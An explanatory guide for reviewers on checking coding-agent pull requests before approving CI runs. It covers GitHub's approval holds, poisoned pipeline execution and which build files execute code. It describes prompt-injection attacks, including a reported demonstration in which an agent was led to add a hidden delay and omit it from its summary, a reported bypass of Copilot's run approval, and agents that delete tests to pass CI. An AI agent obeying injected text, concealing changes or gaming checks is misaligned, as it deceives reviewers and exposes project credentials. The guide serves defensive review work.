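# Reviewing Agent-Written Pull Requests Before Approving CI Runs

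## What a CI run does with code an agent wrote

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task, edits a repository (a project's files and their history) and proposes the changes with little supervision. It proposes them in a pull request, which is a request to merge the changes into the project. Other people can examine the changes before the merge. Many projects also use continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds and tests the software when someone proposes a change. A CI run is one round of this building and testing on one version of the code.

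On some platforms, a CI run on an agent's pull request does not start until a person looks at the changes and approves the run. That person has to decide, before the run produces any test results, whether the project's own machines should execute code that no human wrote and perhaps no human has read.

### From issue to merge

Suppose a small web application exports reports that show every date a day early. A user describes the bug in an issue, an entry in the project's list of problems and requests. A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. According to GitHub, the agent then receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, but not comments added later.

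The agent then creates a branch, a parallel line of the project's history that leaves the main version untouched. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent opens a draft pull request linked to the issue, starts a session on a temporary machine, and pushes commits (saved sets of changes) to the branch as it works. On that machine it can explore the code, edit files, and run tests and linters (programs that look for common mistakes). GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* states that each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes and each task can produce at most one pull request. When the agent finishes, it requests the maintainer's review.

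The maintainer now has a diff to read, which shows the lines the agent added and removed in each file. Suppose this one covers four files. Two lines change in the function that formats dates, and a new test checks a date close to midnight. The manifest, which declares the packages the project needs, has a new entry for a time-zone library. The lockfile has changed by three hundred lines because the library depends on other packages. This generated file records the exact version, source and checksum of every package installed, and it is tedious to read.

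CI runs next, following instructions in workflow files, which are also stored in the repository. These files set when CI runs, what it executes and with which permissions. GitHub keeps them in `.github/workflows`, and other CI systems, such as GitLab and Jenkins, have equivalents. A workflow consists of jobs. Each job runs on a runner, a machine that either the platform or the project's owner supplies, and each step of a job runs a script or a reusable extension called an action. For the date fix, the runner would copy the proposed code, install the packages, build the application and run the tests, including the new one.

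Some jobs need credentials, for instance to download a private package or upload a finished build. A secret is a credential that the platform stores and makes available to CI jobs. GitHub also gives each job a job token, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which is a short-lived credential that lets the job act on its own repository. If the checks pass and a reviewer approves, someone merges the branch, which adds the date fix to the project.

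### Why the run is itself a risk

CI checks code largely by executing it. This happens least obviously during installation. *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* (Palo Alto Networks, 2023) notes that package managers often run a package's own scripts as soon as they download it, on the same machine. Building the application runs the project's build scripts, and tests can do whatever the runner's user account can do. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* adds that configuration files can also carry executable code, and warns that "Execution does not require an obvious build step."

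So the time-zone library in the example executes on the runner before anyone has agreed to add it to the project. If the library is malicious, closing the pull request an hour later does not help much, because that cannot retrieve any data the code has already copied off the machine.

According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, commands on a runner can read secrets that the workflow has loaded, send them to an outside server, and use the job token to alter the repository if the token's permissions allow it. GitHub masks secrets in the run's log but does not consider masking a true security boundary. The token expires when the job ends, but an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, describes a slower attack in which malicious files enter a cache, and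 a later release job restores and executes them with more privileged credentials than the first job had.

Attackers target CI runners. In its 2026 report on leaked credentials, the security vendor GitGuardian found that 59% of the machines compromised in one early wave of software package attacks were CI runners. Those infections spread through poisoned packages rather than agents' pull requests, so the figure is evidence of how exposed runners are but doesn't measure how often agents expose them.

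The agent has probably run the same tests during its session without harm, but that is only limited evidence that a CI run will be safe. The session's machine had restricted internet access, one of the protections GitHub lists for its agent. The project's workflows may have secrets and privileges that the session lacked, and hostile code can check which kind of machine it is on before acting.

### Approval to run and approval to merge

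An agent's pull request therefore requires two decisions. A person gives approval to run, which lets CI execute the proposed code, and a reviewer gives approval to merge, which allows the change into the project. GitHub has a separate button for approval to run, and its *Review output from Copilot* advises people to inspect the changes, especially those to workflow files, before clicking it.

Approving a CI run and approving a merge call for different reading. Clumsy code, a duplicated helper function, or a fix that misses half the bug are all reasons to refuse a merge, but they don't harm the runner, and running the tests may be the quickest way to find such faults. Before a run, a one-line change to a build script deserves more suspicion than two hundred lines of awkward date handling. The reviewer also has less evidence at this stage, only the diff and the task, because the checks haven't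 produced results yet.

Maintainers can usually revert a bad merge, but they can't undo a credential leak. They have to replace the credential and then find out what someone did with it in the meantime.

GitHub has different rules about who may make the two decisions. Any user with write access can start the run, but the person who asked Copilot for the pull request cannot supply the approval that a repository requires before a merge. The maintainer who assigned the date bug can therefore run the code alone but needs a colleague's approval to merge it, so the code may run before a second person reviews it.

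### Prompt injection and the diff

An agent can produce harmful changes by accident, for example by adding a package whose name it made up and which an attacker has since registered. Someone can also steer it into producing them through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system follows them, although its user did not give them. This works because the task, the source code and every other document reach the language model as text, and the model does not reliably separate its user's instructions from those in a document. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls injection through third-party text the primary threat to coding agents.

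An attacker could influence the agent through many of the things it reads while fixing the date bug. A stranger may have written the issue or commented on it. The agent may look up a web page about time zones, or read the repository's documentation or its instruction files, which tell agents how to behave and are often named `AGENTS.md`. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* also lists error messages and package release notes. Instruction files are an especially good target because agents read them again in later sessions, so one successful edit keeps working.

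GitHub reduces some of these risks. Only people with write access can start its coding agent, the agent never receives comments from anyone else, and a filter removes hidden characters from the text it does receive. However, an outsider can still write instructions in the visible text of an issue, and a maintainer may assign that issue to the agent in good faith.

If an injection succeeds, probably nobody will notice during the session, because the agent works in the background and people delegate to it so they don't have to watch. GitHub links each of the agent's commits to a session log, which a suspicious reviewer can check later. The agent can push to only one branch and cannot merge its own work, so any change it makes to the project must go through the pull request, where it waits for a person to review it.

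Within the pull request, the diff is better evidence than the description. The platform computes the diff from the files, while the agent writes the description, and an injected instruction can cover both tasks. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a demonstration of this against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NVIDIA's security testers built a malicious package that recognised when it was running inside Codex and then wrote its own instruction file. The file told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and to leave the delay out of the pull request's summary. Someone who read only the summary would have missed it, though the delay was there in the code. (The diff has a blind spot of its own. If an injected instruction made the agent leak data during the session, the files it later proposed need not contain any trace of that.)

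### Poisoned pipeline execution

Security specialists had described this danger before coding agents were widely used. The fourth of the ten CI security risks that OWASP listed in 2022 is poisoned pipeline execution (CICD-SEC-4), in which an attacker changes files that a CI system executes so that it runs the attacker's commands. A pipeline is the sequence of steps in a CI run. The attacker doesn't need access to the build machines, because those machines fetch their instructions from the repository. The full entry in Palo Alto Networks' edition of the list distinguishes direct, indirect and public forms of the attack.

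In the direct form, the attacker changes the workflow file. GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests takes this file from the proposed version of the project, not from the version already in place, so the edit takes effect in the run that the reviewer is about to approve. The edited file can also request secrets that the original never used, and GitHub's rules determine whether the job receives them.

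The indirect form works when the attacker can't change the workflow file, for example because CI always reads it from a protected branch. The attacker instead changes a file that the workflow calls. In one of Palo Alto Networks' examples, a trusted configuration file loads cloud credentials for the build stage and then runs `make`, a common build tool that takes its commands from the pull request's Makefile. The attacker has less freedom than in the direct form and can use only the credentials loaded for that stage, but those may be enough. Scripts, test files and linter settings can be used the same way. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* (2023) points out that even a complete list of the files a workflow calls would miss some that an attacker could use, because each of those files can call others.

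The public form is defined by who can start the run, and it can use either technique. Normally an attacker would need an engineer's permissions to change the relevant files. But a public project may accept pull requests from anyone, usually from a fork, which is the outsider's own copy of the repository. If CI executes that code without review, an anonymous outsider can poison the pipeline. GitHub's ordinary trigger gives runs from forks a read-only job token and no other secrets. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), the serious cases arise when a project uses a more privileged trigger and then executes the fork's code, or when the runner is a machine inside the organisation's own network.

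Coding agents make it harder to separate insiders from outsiders. An outsider who can't push a branch to the repository may still be able to write an issue. If that issue contains a prompt injection, a maintainer hands it to an agent, and the injection works, the agent makes the outsider's change on a branch inside the repository, with the agent's permissions. This risk follows from how issues, agents and repository permissions work together, but it is not yet a common finding from real incidents. MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques lists five groups and malicious programs under poisoned pipeline execution, and none of its short descriptions mentions a manipulated coding agent.

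### What reviewers look for

The main advice to reviewers is to check for three things before approving a run: unexpected dependency versions, edits to workflow files, and changes unrelated to the task in infrastructure files, which describe the servers, containers and cloud permissions a project uses. OWASP's advice on coding with AI covers all three among a longer set of files, and GitHub singles out workflows. In GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, Andrea Griffiths tells reviewers to read workflow files, test settings and build scripts before any application code.

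The run will also execute hostile commands in application code or tests, but the reviewer can read those in the diff. When a lockfile changes a version number, the diff shows only a few new characters, not the code that the runner will download and execute as a result. An edit to a workflow file can change the commands in the run, or leave them alone and widen the job's permissions. Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from infrastructure files, can execute commands even when CI runs it only to preview a change, and projects often give the preview the same credentials as the actual deployment. Lockfiles, workflow files and infrastructure files are worth checking first because a text change in any of them can lead to executed commands or wider access.

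## Which agent pull requests wait for approval, and what their runs can reach

Before reading an agent's diff closely, a reviewer should check whether CI has already run on it. That depends mostly on which account pushed the code. GitHub holds CI runs for its own agent, Copilot, until a person approves them. But if a colleague had fixed the date bug with an agent on a laptop, and the agent had pushed the branch under the colleague's name, GitHub would have treated it as an ordinary push from a team member and started CI without waiting for approval.

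The pull request's page usually shows whether runs are waiting for approval. If they are, the merge box (the panel with the merge button) also has a button for approving them. If the checks are in progress or have results, the proposed code has probably executed already. By then it is too late to stop the run, but the diff is still worth reading to find out whether someone needs to replace a credential.

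The reviewer also needs to know which secrets the run can reach and what its job token may do. The table gives GitHub's defaults, most of which a project can change. `github-actions[bot]` is the account a workflow acts as when it uses its job token, and Dependabot is GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. "Ordinary" access is what a team member's run would have.

| Origin of the pull request | Does CI wait? | Who can approve the run? | Secrets within reach | What the job token may do |
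|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Yes, unless an administrator has removed the hold | Anyone with write access | Ordinary secrets | Ordinary permissions, which may include writing |
| `github-actions[bot]` | Yes, since June 2026 | Anyone with write access | Ordinary secrets | Ordinary permissions |
| A fork | Depends on the contributor and the project's policy | Anyone with write access | None, under the ordinary trigger | Read only |
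| Dependabot | No | No approval needed | Only secrets stored separately for Dependabot | Read only, unless the workflow file grants more |
| An agent using its own app or a user's account, on a branch inside the repository | Usually not | No approval needed | Ordinary secrets | Ordinary permissions |

### How GitHub holds Copilot's runs

When Copilot pushes its first commit for the date fix, GitHub by default holds the workflows that the push would normally start. The maintainer, or anyone else with write access, reads the changed files, then returns to the merge box and clicks "Approve and run workflows" to run them on the branch.

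Copilot pushes commits while it works and when someone asks for changes in a comment. GitHub holds the workflow runs each time Copilot pushes to a pull request, so the reviewer has to review later commits and approve their runs separately. If no one approves the waiting runs, GitHub deletes them after more than 30 days, according to its *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

Copilot's commits name Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. GitHub marks them "Verified" because they carry a cryptographic signature. The mark confirms that Copilot made the commit and that nobody altered it afterwards. It isn't evidence that Copilot was following the right person's instructions, since a commit that resulted from a prompt injection would carry the same mark. A colleague's pull request may also contain commits from Copilot, because GitHub lets the agent push to an existing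 pull request's branch when someone mentions `@copilot` there. Reviewers can find these by checking the author of each commit as well as who opened the pull request.

Whether GitHub holds a run for approval depends on who triggers it. GitHub released the agent as a public preview on 19 May 2025. Two days later, *Copilot or Coconspirator*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, reported that an outsider could get Copilot to commit a new workflow and then start it from the outsider's own account. The workflow ran without a maintainer's approval because GitHub held only the runs that Copilot triggered. GitHub closed this route within days. Since December 2025, the trigger Khan used has also taken its workflow file only from the project's default branch, so it can no longer run a workflow from an agent's branch. Khan also reported a second weakness, which still worked on 2 December 2025, and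 withheld the details until GitHub had fixed it.

### The setting that removes the hold

Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement. The setting, "Require approval for workflow runs", is in the repository's Copilot settings and is on by default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for approval delays finding out whether Copilot's work passes its tests, and that some projects may prefer speed despite the risks.

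GitHub's documentation for the setting warns that, without the hold, running workflows "may allow unreviewed code written by Copilot to gain write access" to the repository or to reach its secrets. I think the warning is accurate, because every push by Copilot then executes with the project's ordinary privileges, and the only decision left to a person is whether to merge.

 Whether a team should make that trade depends on its other protections.

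Only administrators can change the setting, so a reviewer with ordinary write access may have to infer its state from whether checks start automatically. The menus may also have moved, because GitHub announced in August 2026 that it would combine the cloud agent and Copilot Chat into a single product no earlier than 28 September. One policy, on by default, would cover the combined product.

### Pull requests from GitHub's own bot

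Some projects run a coding agent inside a CI workflow instead of assigning it an issue. GitHub sells a ready-made version, Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the agent has read-only access by default and that separate jobs do any writing, but that these protections don't cover workflows in which the project grants write permissions directly or adds custom jobs.

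An agent of this kind normally opens its pull request with the workflow's job token, so the pull request appears under the name `github-actions[bot]`. GitHub used to run no CI on such pull requests, because a workflow that triggers workflows can end up triggering itself. As a result, people could merge a change without noticing that it was untested. Since June 2026, GitHub has created the runs but held them until someone with write access approves them. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* presents this behaviour as matching Copilot's.

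According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, when a workflow uses its job token to open, update or reopen a pull request, GitHub holds the resulting runs for approval and shows a banner in the merge box. Other pull request changes made with that token, such as adding a label or editing the description, create no runs. If the workflow instead uses a personal access token (a credential that acts as a particular user) or the token of a GitHub App (an integration with its own identity), the runs start without an approval prompt.

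Many projects may already have such a token. GitHub's *Triggering CI*, written before the June change, explains how to get checks running on an agentic workflow's pull requests. The project stores a personal access token or sets up an app, and the workflow uses that identity to push an empty commit after opening the pull request. This commit starts CI normally. Projects that still use this setup probably skip the approval that GitHub has since introduced. A reviewer can recognise them by the empty commit at the end of the branch.

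The same thing can happen by accident on Copilot's branches, where GitHub invites reviewers to push their own commits. If a teammate pushes a typo fix, CI will probably run on the whole branch, including Copilot commits that nobody has approved, because the push came from a person. It is therefore sensible to read the agent's changes before pushing to its branch.

### What the run can reach once it starts

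GitHub compares Copilot to an outside contributor to an open source project. Runs from both wait for approval, but Copilot's have more access. An outside contributor normally works in a fork, whose ordinary runs generally get neither a writable token nor secrets, according to Houwing's *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (2026). Copilot works on a branch inside the repository, and its runs have ordinary privileges once someone approves them. Khan points out that GitHub relies on the manual approval alone to contain the risk.

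Those privileges vary widely between projects. A job receives the secrets that its workflow file refers to. If the agent hasn't changed the workflow files, the reviewer can search them for references to `secrets` and get a fairly good list of the secrets at risk. Suppose the web application's test workflow loads one secret, a token for downloading private packages. If the new time-zone library is malicious, it could steal that token. If the agent has edited a workflow file, the reviewer can no longer rely on the existing references.

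The `permissions` entry in the workflow file sets what the job token can do. If there is no entry, the repository's default applies. According to Houwing (2026) in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, the token could originally read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, and existing ones had to opt in. An older project whose workflows have no `permissions` entry may therefore give an agent's code a token that can write.

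In older projects, workflows may still be able to approve pull requests. Houwing notes that such an approval could satisfy a rule requiring one before a merge. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but left the permissive option on to avoid breaking existing workflows. If nobody has tightened a repository's settings, code in a CI run might be able to approve the pull request it came from. Someone who meant only to let the tests run could then help the change meet its merge requirements.

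### Forks and Dependabot

An outside contributor's coding agent usually opens pull requests to a public project from a fork. Since April 2021, GitHub has required someone with write access to approve CI runs for first-time contributors. Projects can extend this requirement to other outside contributors, and since November 2022 GitHub has offered a similar one for forks of private repositories. Under the first-time rule, runs may start without approval if the account has contributed before, even if a person wrote the earlier contribution and an agent wrote the new one.

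The main exception to the limits on forks is the `pull_request_target` trigger. Workflows it starts run in the context of the original repository, can reach its secrets, and don't wait for the approval that fork runs otherwise need. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that the platform would block this trigger in public repositories from 2 December 2026 unless a project's policy explicitly allows it. Private and internal repositories keep the old behaviour, so their reviewers still need to know whether any workflow uses it.

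Restricting the token and secrets reduces what a hostile run can take directly, but the run can still poison the cache that a later release job restores. Houwing recounts that Khan demonstrated this in 2024 using neither secrets nor a token with write access.

Dependabot, an earlier kind of automated contributor, opens pull requests that raise dependency versions, and CI starts on them without approval. GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* explains that the platform treats these runs as if they came from a fork, although the branch is inside the repository. The job token is read-only, and the job can use only secrets stored separately for Dependabot. These restrictions remain even if someone with wider access reruns the job manually.

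GitHub lets Dependabot's runs start without approval but limits what they can reach, while Copilot's runs wait for approval and then get ordinary access. The limits on Dependabot are safer because they still work when nobody reads the diff, or when somebody reads it badly. A malicious package in a Dependabot update can execute on the runner but has much less to steal. With Copilot, safety depends on one person reviewing the diff correctly, and a mistaken approval exposes whatever the workflows normally use.

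Because of these restrictions, workflows that need to write to the repository or use a normal secret fail when Dependabot triggers them. This happens often enough that GitHub has a help page about it. GitHub suggests several remedies, including copying the needed secret into Dependabot's separate store, widening the token's permissions in the workflow file, and moving part of the work to `pull_request_target`. Each restores some of the access the default removed, so a reviewer who relies on Dependabot's restrictions should check that the project still has them.

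### Agents from other companies

The same agent can fall under different rules depending on how someone starts it. Since February 2026, people have been able to assign issues to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex within GitHub, much as they do with Copilot. GitHub says its safeguards and limits for Copilot also apply to these agents. The hold on workflow runs is one of Copilot's listed protections, so it should cover them, but GitHub's statement is general and doesn't describe the approval button for these agents. A team can test this by giving the agent a harmless task and seeing whether the checks wait for approval.

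GitHub's automatic scans of agents' code don't determine whether CI starts without approval. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extends to these agents a set of checks for vulnerable code, known bad dependencies and leaked credentials. The scans run before the pull request is complete, and the agent tries to fix any problems before finishing it.

Outside that integration, an agent's runs may start without approval. Codex and Claude Code can also work from a developer's own machine, and products such as Cursor and Google's Jules can push to GitHub through their own apps or a user's account. Khan wrote at the end of 2025 that Copilot had a general rule that its pushes would start no workflows, that GitHub did not offer this rule to other apps, and that this was unfair to competitors who wanted to integrate securely. GitHub's documentation on tokens still describes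 runs that start without the approval prompt when automation uses an app's or a user's token. The 2026 changes cover GitHub's own bot and the partner agents that run within GitHub, but they show no sign of a setting that would let any vendor hold its agent's runs for approval.

It is safest for reviewers to assume that CI starts as soon as these agents push to a branch inside the repository. If an agent works from a fork, the fork rules apply, including the approval requirement for first-time contributors. Administrators can use workflow execution protections to stop chosen accounts from triggering workflows, but this blocks the runs rather than holding them for review.

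An agent that uses a person's account is also hard to spot. Its commits may carry only the developer's name, and the developer may not mention the agent. In the laptop example, the only clue might be the colleague's remark that the fix took five minutes. A team that wants to treat agents' changes differently has to ask people to say when they have used an agent, or give its agents their own accounts.

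### The automatic hold on suspicious runs

In July 2026 GitHub introduced another hold, which responds to the run itself and not only to the account behind it. Attackers had been using stolen GitHub credentials to push malicious workflows, which then stole more credentials from CI. According to GitHub's announcement, the platform now holds runs in public repositories that it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access reviews and approves them through an authenticated web session. After approval, the workflow continues normally, with its access unchanged.

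Requiring a web session should prevent an attacker who has stolen only an access token from approving the run, although an attacker who controls a collaborator's logged-in browser might still be able to approve it. Projects don't need to configure anything.

According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), GitHub has not disclosed the signals or thresholds it uses to decide which runs to hold, or the rate of false alarms it expects. Without that information, nobody outside GitHub can say how likely a held run is to be malicious, or how many malicious runs start anyway. A hold on an agent's pull request is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the run is safe.

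GitHub designed the hold for a narrow purpose, to stop malicious workflow files pushed with stolen credentials. An agent that has followed a prompt injection pushes with valid credentials, and it may change a test or a dependency rather than a workflow file. The announcement gives no reason to expect the hold to catch that. The hold doesn't apply to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that organisations run on their own machines. But in a public repository where an agent pushes through its own app, it may be the only hold that GitHub applies.

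### GitLab and Azure Pipelines

Other CI systems also distinguish mainly between forks and branches inside the project. GitLab normally runs the pipeline for a fork's merge request (its name for a pull request) in the fork, which can't access the original project's secrets. A member of the original project can run the pipeline in that project instead, after GitLab shows a warning. Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's CI service, withholds secrets from builds of GitHub forks by default, and a team can require one of its members to post a comment before a build starts. An agent that pushes to a branch inside the project avoids the fork rules on both systems. Two other settings can still apply, if someone has enabled them beforehand. GitLab can reserve variables for protected branches, and Azure Pipelines can require the comment for every pull request to a GitHub repository.

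## Comparing the changed files with the task

Agents often edit files unrelated to their task, and a reviewer who concentrates on the requested fix can miss those edits. OWASP calls this oversight the most common failure in reviewing agents' code, although it gives no figures. Reviewers are less likely to miss unrelated edits if they compare the list of changed files with the task before reading any code closely.

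Suppose the web application from the earlier examples has a second date bug. When customers upload spreadsheets, it reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, but they mean 3 April. A customer reports this in an issue, and a maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot. The resulting pull request changes five files: the source file that parses dates, its test, the lockfile, the workflow file that runs the tests, and the Dockerfile. A Dockerfile lists the commands for building a container image, which packages a program with the system software it needs. The agent's description mentions only the parser and the new test. GitHub is holding the CI run until someone approves it.

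### Writing down the expected files

Before opening the diff, the reviewer should reread the issue and write down which files the fix should need. For this bug, those are the date parser and its test. If the agent used a date library, the manifest and lockfile would change too. Nothing in the issue requires a change to the workflow or container image.

Listing the expected files first helps because a change often comes with a plausible reason. A Dockerfile comment about time-zone data may seem sensible to a reviewer already thinking about dates, but that reviewer probably would not have predicted that the fix needed a Dockerfile change. The list will sometimes be wrong, particularly for a part of the project the reviewer doesn't know well. An unexpected file is a reason to ask why it changed before approving the CI run.

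The issue may not contain the whole task. GitHub also sends Copilot any instructions that the maintainer typed when assigning the issue. Anyone who can direct the agent may have asked for more work later by mentioning `@copilot` in a comment on the pull request. If a colleague wrote "please update the base image while you're there", that would explain the Dockerfile change. Asking the person who assigned the issue is usually the quickest way to find out whether the agent received other instructions.

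Some tasks, such as "Improve date handling", are too vague for this comparison because they could justify edits almost anywhere. In her review guide for GitHub, Griffiths suggests requesting a smaller pull request when the reviewer can't describe the current one's purpose in one sentence, or when it touches more than five unrelated files. If the run is still held, this causes little more than a delay, since CI hasn't executed anything yet.

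### Listing every changed file

The reviewer then needs the complete list of changed files, including any that GitHub has collapsed. GitHub hides the contents of generated files in diffs by default. A project can mark files as generated in `.gitattributes`, a settings file in the repository, and GitHub treats some files, such as lockfiles, as generated without any mark. The reviewer has to expand each collapsed file to see what changed in it.

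An edit to `.gitattributes` is worth reading early because someone could use it to hide changes to a script. Normally the edit marks a file that a tool actually generates, and the reviewer can check this by opening that file.

In GitHub's command-line tool, `gh pr diff --name-only <number>` prints the names of the files changed in a pull request. This avoids the collapsing and makes it easy to compare the changed files with the expected ones. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) suggests using the number of files and commits as early indicators of an agent's scope, instead of relying only on the number of changed lines. That fits the example, where the three unexpected files might contain a dozen changed lines in total.

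Reviewers can read the branch in a browser without executing its code. Installing its packages or running its tests on a laptop executes that code where it can access the reviewer's own credentials, so trying the branch locally first is no safer than approving the CI run and may be less safe.

### Sorting the files and choosing what to read first

The reviewer can now sort the files into those that CI runs to build and test the code, those that determine what CI installs, and the rest. The table sorts the example's files this way.

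| Changed file | What the run does with it | Does the task explain the change? |
|---|---|---|
| `.github/workflows/test.yml` | Takes its commands and permissions from it | No |
| `Dockerfile` | Executes its commands to build the image | No |
| `package-lock.json` | Installs the packages it lists | Not obviously, because the manifest hasn't changed |
| `src/parseDate.js` | Executes it during the tests | Yes |
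| `tests/parseDate.test.js` | Executes it during the tests | Yes |

The reviewer looks at the workflow file and the Dockerfile first, then the lockfile. The workflow file and lockfile each need separate checks, but finding them changed in a fix for day-first dates is already odd enough to look into.

The reviewer can read the parser and its test last, but should still read them before approving the run, because CI executes them too and they can do just as much damage. At this stage it is enough to look for code that a date parser doesn't need, such as code that contacts a server, starts another program or reads environment variables, where CI often puts credentials. The tests can check whether the parser handles leap years correctly.

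GitHub has published two different orders for reviewing agents' work. Griffiths starts with the files that control CI, mainly because agents that fail CI sometimes get it to pass by removing tests or skipping steps. GitHub's general guide to reviewing AI-generated code says "Always run automated tests and static analysis tools first." That is good advice when the tests can't access anything worth stealing. But when a run is held for approval and has ordinary access to secrets, running the tests first would mean approving the run before reading the changes on which the approval is supposed to depend.

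### Files that CI executes indirectly

The reviewer can find the files in the first group by opening the workflow on the project's main branch and following each command. In the example, the test workflow builds the container image, installs the packages and calls `npm test`. That last command runs a script defined in `package.json`. The script starts a test runner, which loads a settings file that may load another file. Tracing this chain takes a while the first time, but a team can list the files and reuse the list, as long as people remember that it is never quite complete.

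Reviewers tend to give these files less attention than program code. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) argue that developers overlook changes to build automation because the files are not part of the program. Their main example is XZ Utils, a compression library with a backdoor that became public in 2024. Attackers had stored the malicious program among the project's test files, where odd-looking compressed data was normal, and altered the build to extract the program and link it into the library.

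Pappas and Gazzillo built a small checker, called Foreman, that records which files each phase of a build opens. Foreman flagged the two files that the attackers had used, but only after someone specified that compilation should not read from the test-file directory. A reviewer can similarly check whether a diff makes a build step read something that only the tests should need. New binary files also deserve suspicion, because the diff can't show their contents as readable text.

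**Package scripts.** `package.json`, the manifest of a JavaScript project, also holds named commands. Most run only when someone calls them, but npm, the usual JavaScript package manager, runs a few automatically when it installs the project, including `postinstall` and `prepare`. If an attacker adds a command under one of those names, it runs before any test starts. GitHub Security Lab found a project whose CI installed packages according to the pull request's own `package.json`, so editing that file was enough to run code on the CI machine. More often, an agent adds a command for developers to call by hand or changes an option in the test command. Some projects legitimately use `prepare` to set up development tools, so the reviewer has to read the command as well as its name.

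**Makefiles.** A Makefile groups commands into named targets, and CI may call only one or two of them. A harmful edit adds a command to a target that CI calls, or to one that target depends on, so the command runs with access to any credentials available to that CI step. Make can also execute shell commands while reading the file, so a changed variable near the top can matter as much as a changed target. An ordinary edit might add a source file to the build or a target that CI never calls.

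**Test configuration.** Test runners load configuration before they run any tests, and some of it is code. pytest, a test runner for Python, automatically runs files named `conftest.py`. Jest, a test runner for JavaScript, can load setup files named in its configuration. Harmful code in these files runs even if every test in the diff is harmless, and it can read whatever the test step can read. An agent fixing a date bug has a good reason to edit such a file, because date tests often fail on machines in other time zones and setting the time zone to UTC fixes that. That change takes about one line and needs no network access. An edit that skips tests or lowers the required test coverage is a reason to refuse a merge, but it doesn't endanger the runner.

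**Dockerfiles.** A Dockerfile matters to the run only if CI builds the image, as it does in the example. Suppose the diff adds one line, with a comment about time-zone data, that downloads a setup script from an outside address and executes it. Whoever controls that address decides what the runner executes, and can replace the script after the reviewer has read it. If the build receives the application's token for private packages, the script may be able to read the token. It can also alter the finished image, which is a bigger problem if a later job publishes it. An innocent version would install the time-zone package from the operating system's usual source. Another common innocent change is to raise the version of the base image, the ready-made image that the Dockerfile starts from.

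**Package-manager settings.** Files such as `.npmrc` for npm and `pip.conf` for Python control where packages come from and how the package manager installs them. A harmful edit can direct downloads to an attacker's server or re-enable install scripts that the project had turned off. The edit may be a single line and can leave the manifest unchanged. A team that has just set up a private package server would have a good reason to edit these files, but someone on the team would know about it. These settings belong in the second group, with the manifest and lockfile.

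**Local CI actions.** A project can define its own actions, usually under `.github/actions`, and call them from its workflows. Editing an action changes what the job runs without changing any file in `.github/workflows`, so a reviewer who checks only that folder will miss the edit. The action can use the job token and any secrets the workflow passes to it. Typical maintenance includes updating a programming language version or changing how the action stores its cache.

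**Infrastructure code.** With Terraform, CI may run a plan, which previews changes to cloud resources, or an apply, which makes them. During a plan, a harmful edit can run commands through an `external` data source (a block that runs a program) or a new provider (a plugin that Terraform downloads and executes). Either can give the attacker the cloud credentials loaded for the preview. During an apply, the edit can also create an account, widen its permissions or open a database to the internet. When the task concerns infrastructure, innocent edits include a larger server or a new label on a resource, and the plan's output should match the requested changes. Files for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, generally do nothing until CI applies them.

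### Infrastructure changes the task doesn't explain

Reviewers can easily approve infrastructure edits without checking them closely when the pull request is about something else. Someone reviewing a date parser may know little about cloud permissions, and the change may look like routine maintenance. But a fix to a function rarely requires new servers, ports or permissions, so even a reviewer who can't judge the details can notice that the edit doesn't seem to match the task.

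Reviewers can ask whether the requested fix would still work without a given change. The day-first bug comes from the order in which the parser reads two numbers. Time-zone data doesn't affect that order, so the new Dockerfile line can't be part of the fix, regardless of its comment. If the bug had involved daylight saving time, the reviewer would have had to check whether the existing image already contained the data.

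The agent may have added such a line for innocent reasons. It may have been unable to run the tests on its own machine and changed the Dockerfile to get past the error, or it may have copied a setup step from elsewhere in the repository. In either case, the maintainer can ask for the Dockerfile change in a separate pull request, where somebody who knows the deployment can review it, without affecting the parser fix.

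OWASP recommends CODEOWNERS rules for sensitive files. On GitHub, these rules name the people who should review changes to particular paths, which brings a knowledgeable reviewer to the pull request. But requiring a code owner's approval before a merge doesn't stop someone else with write access from approving the CI run first.

### Agent instruction files

Changes to `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` or `.github/copilot-instructions.md` need separate treatment. An ordinary test run doesn't execute these files, so they usually pose little danger to the runner. But they affect later agent sessions, possibly even before the merge if someone asks an agent for more changes on the same branch. Some projects run an agent inside CI. If that agent takes its instructions from the proposed branch, these files belong with those that CI executes.

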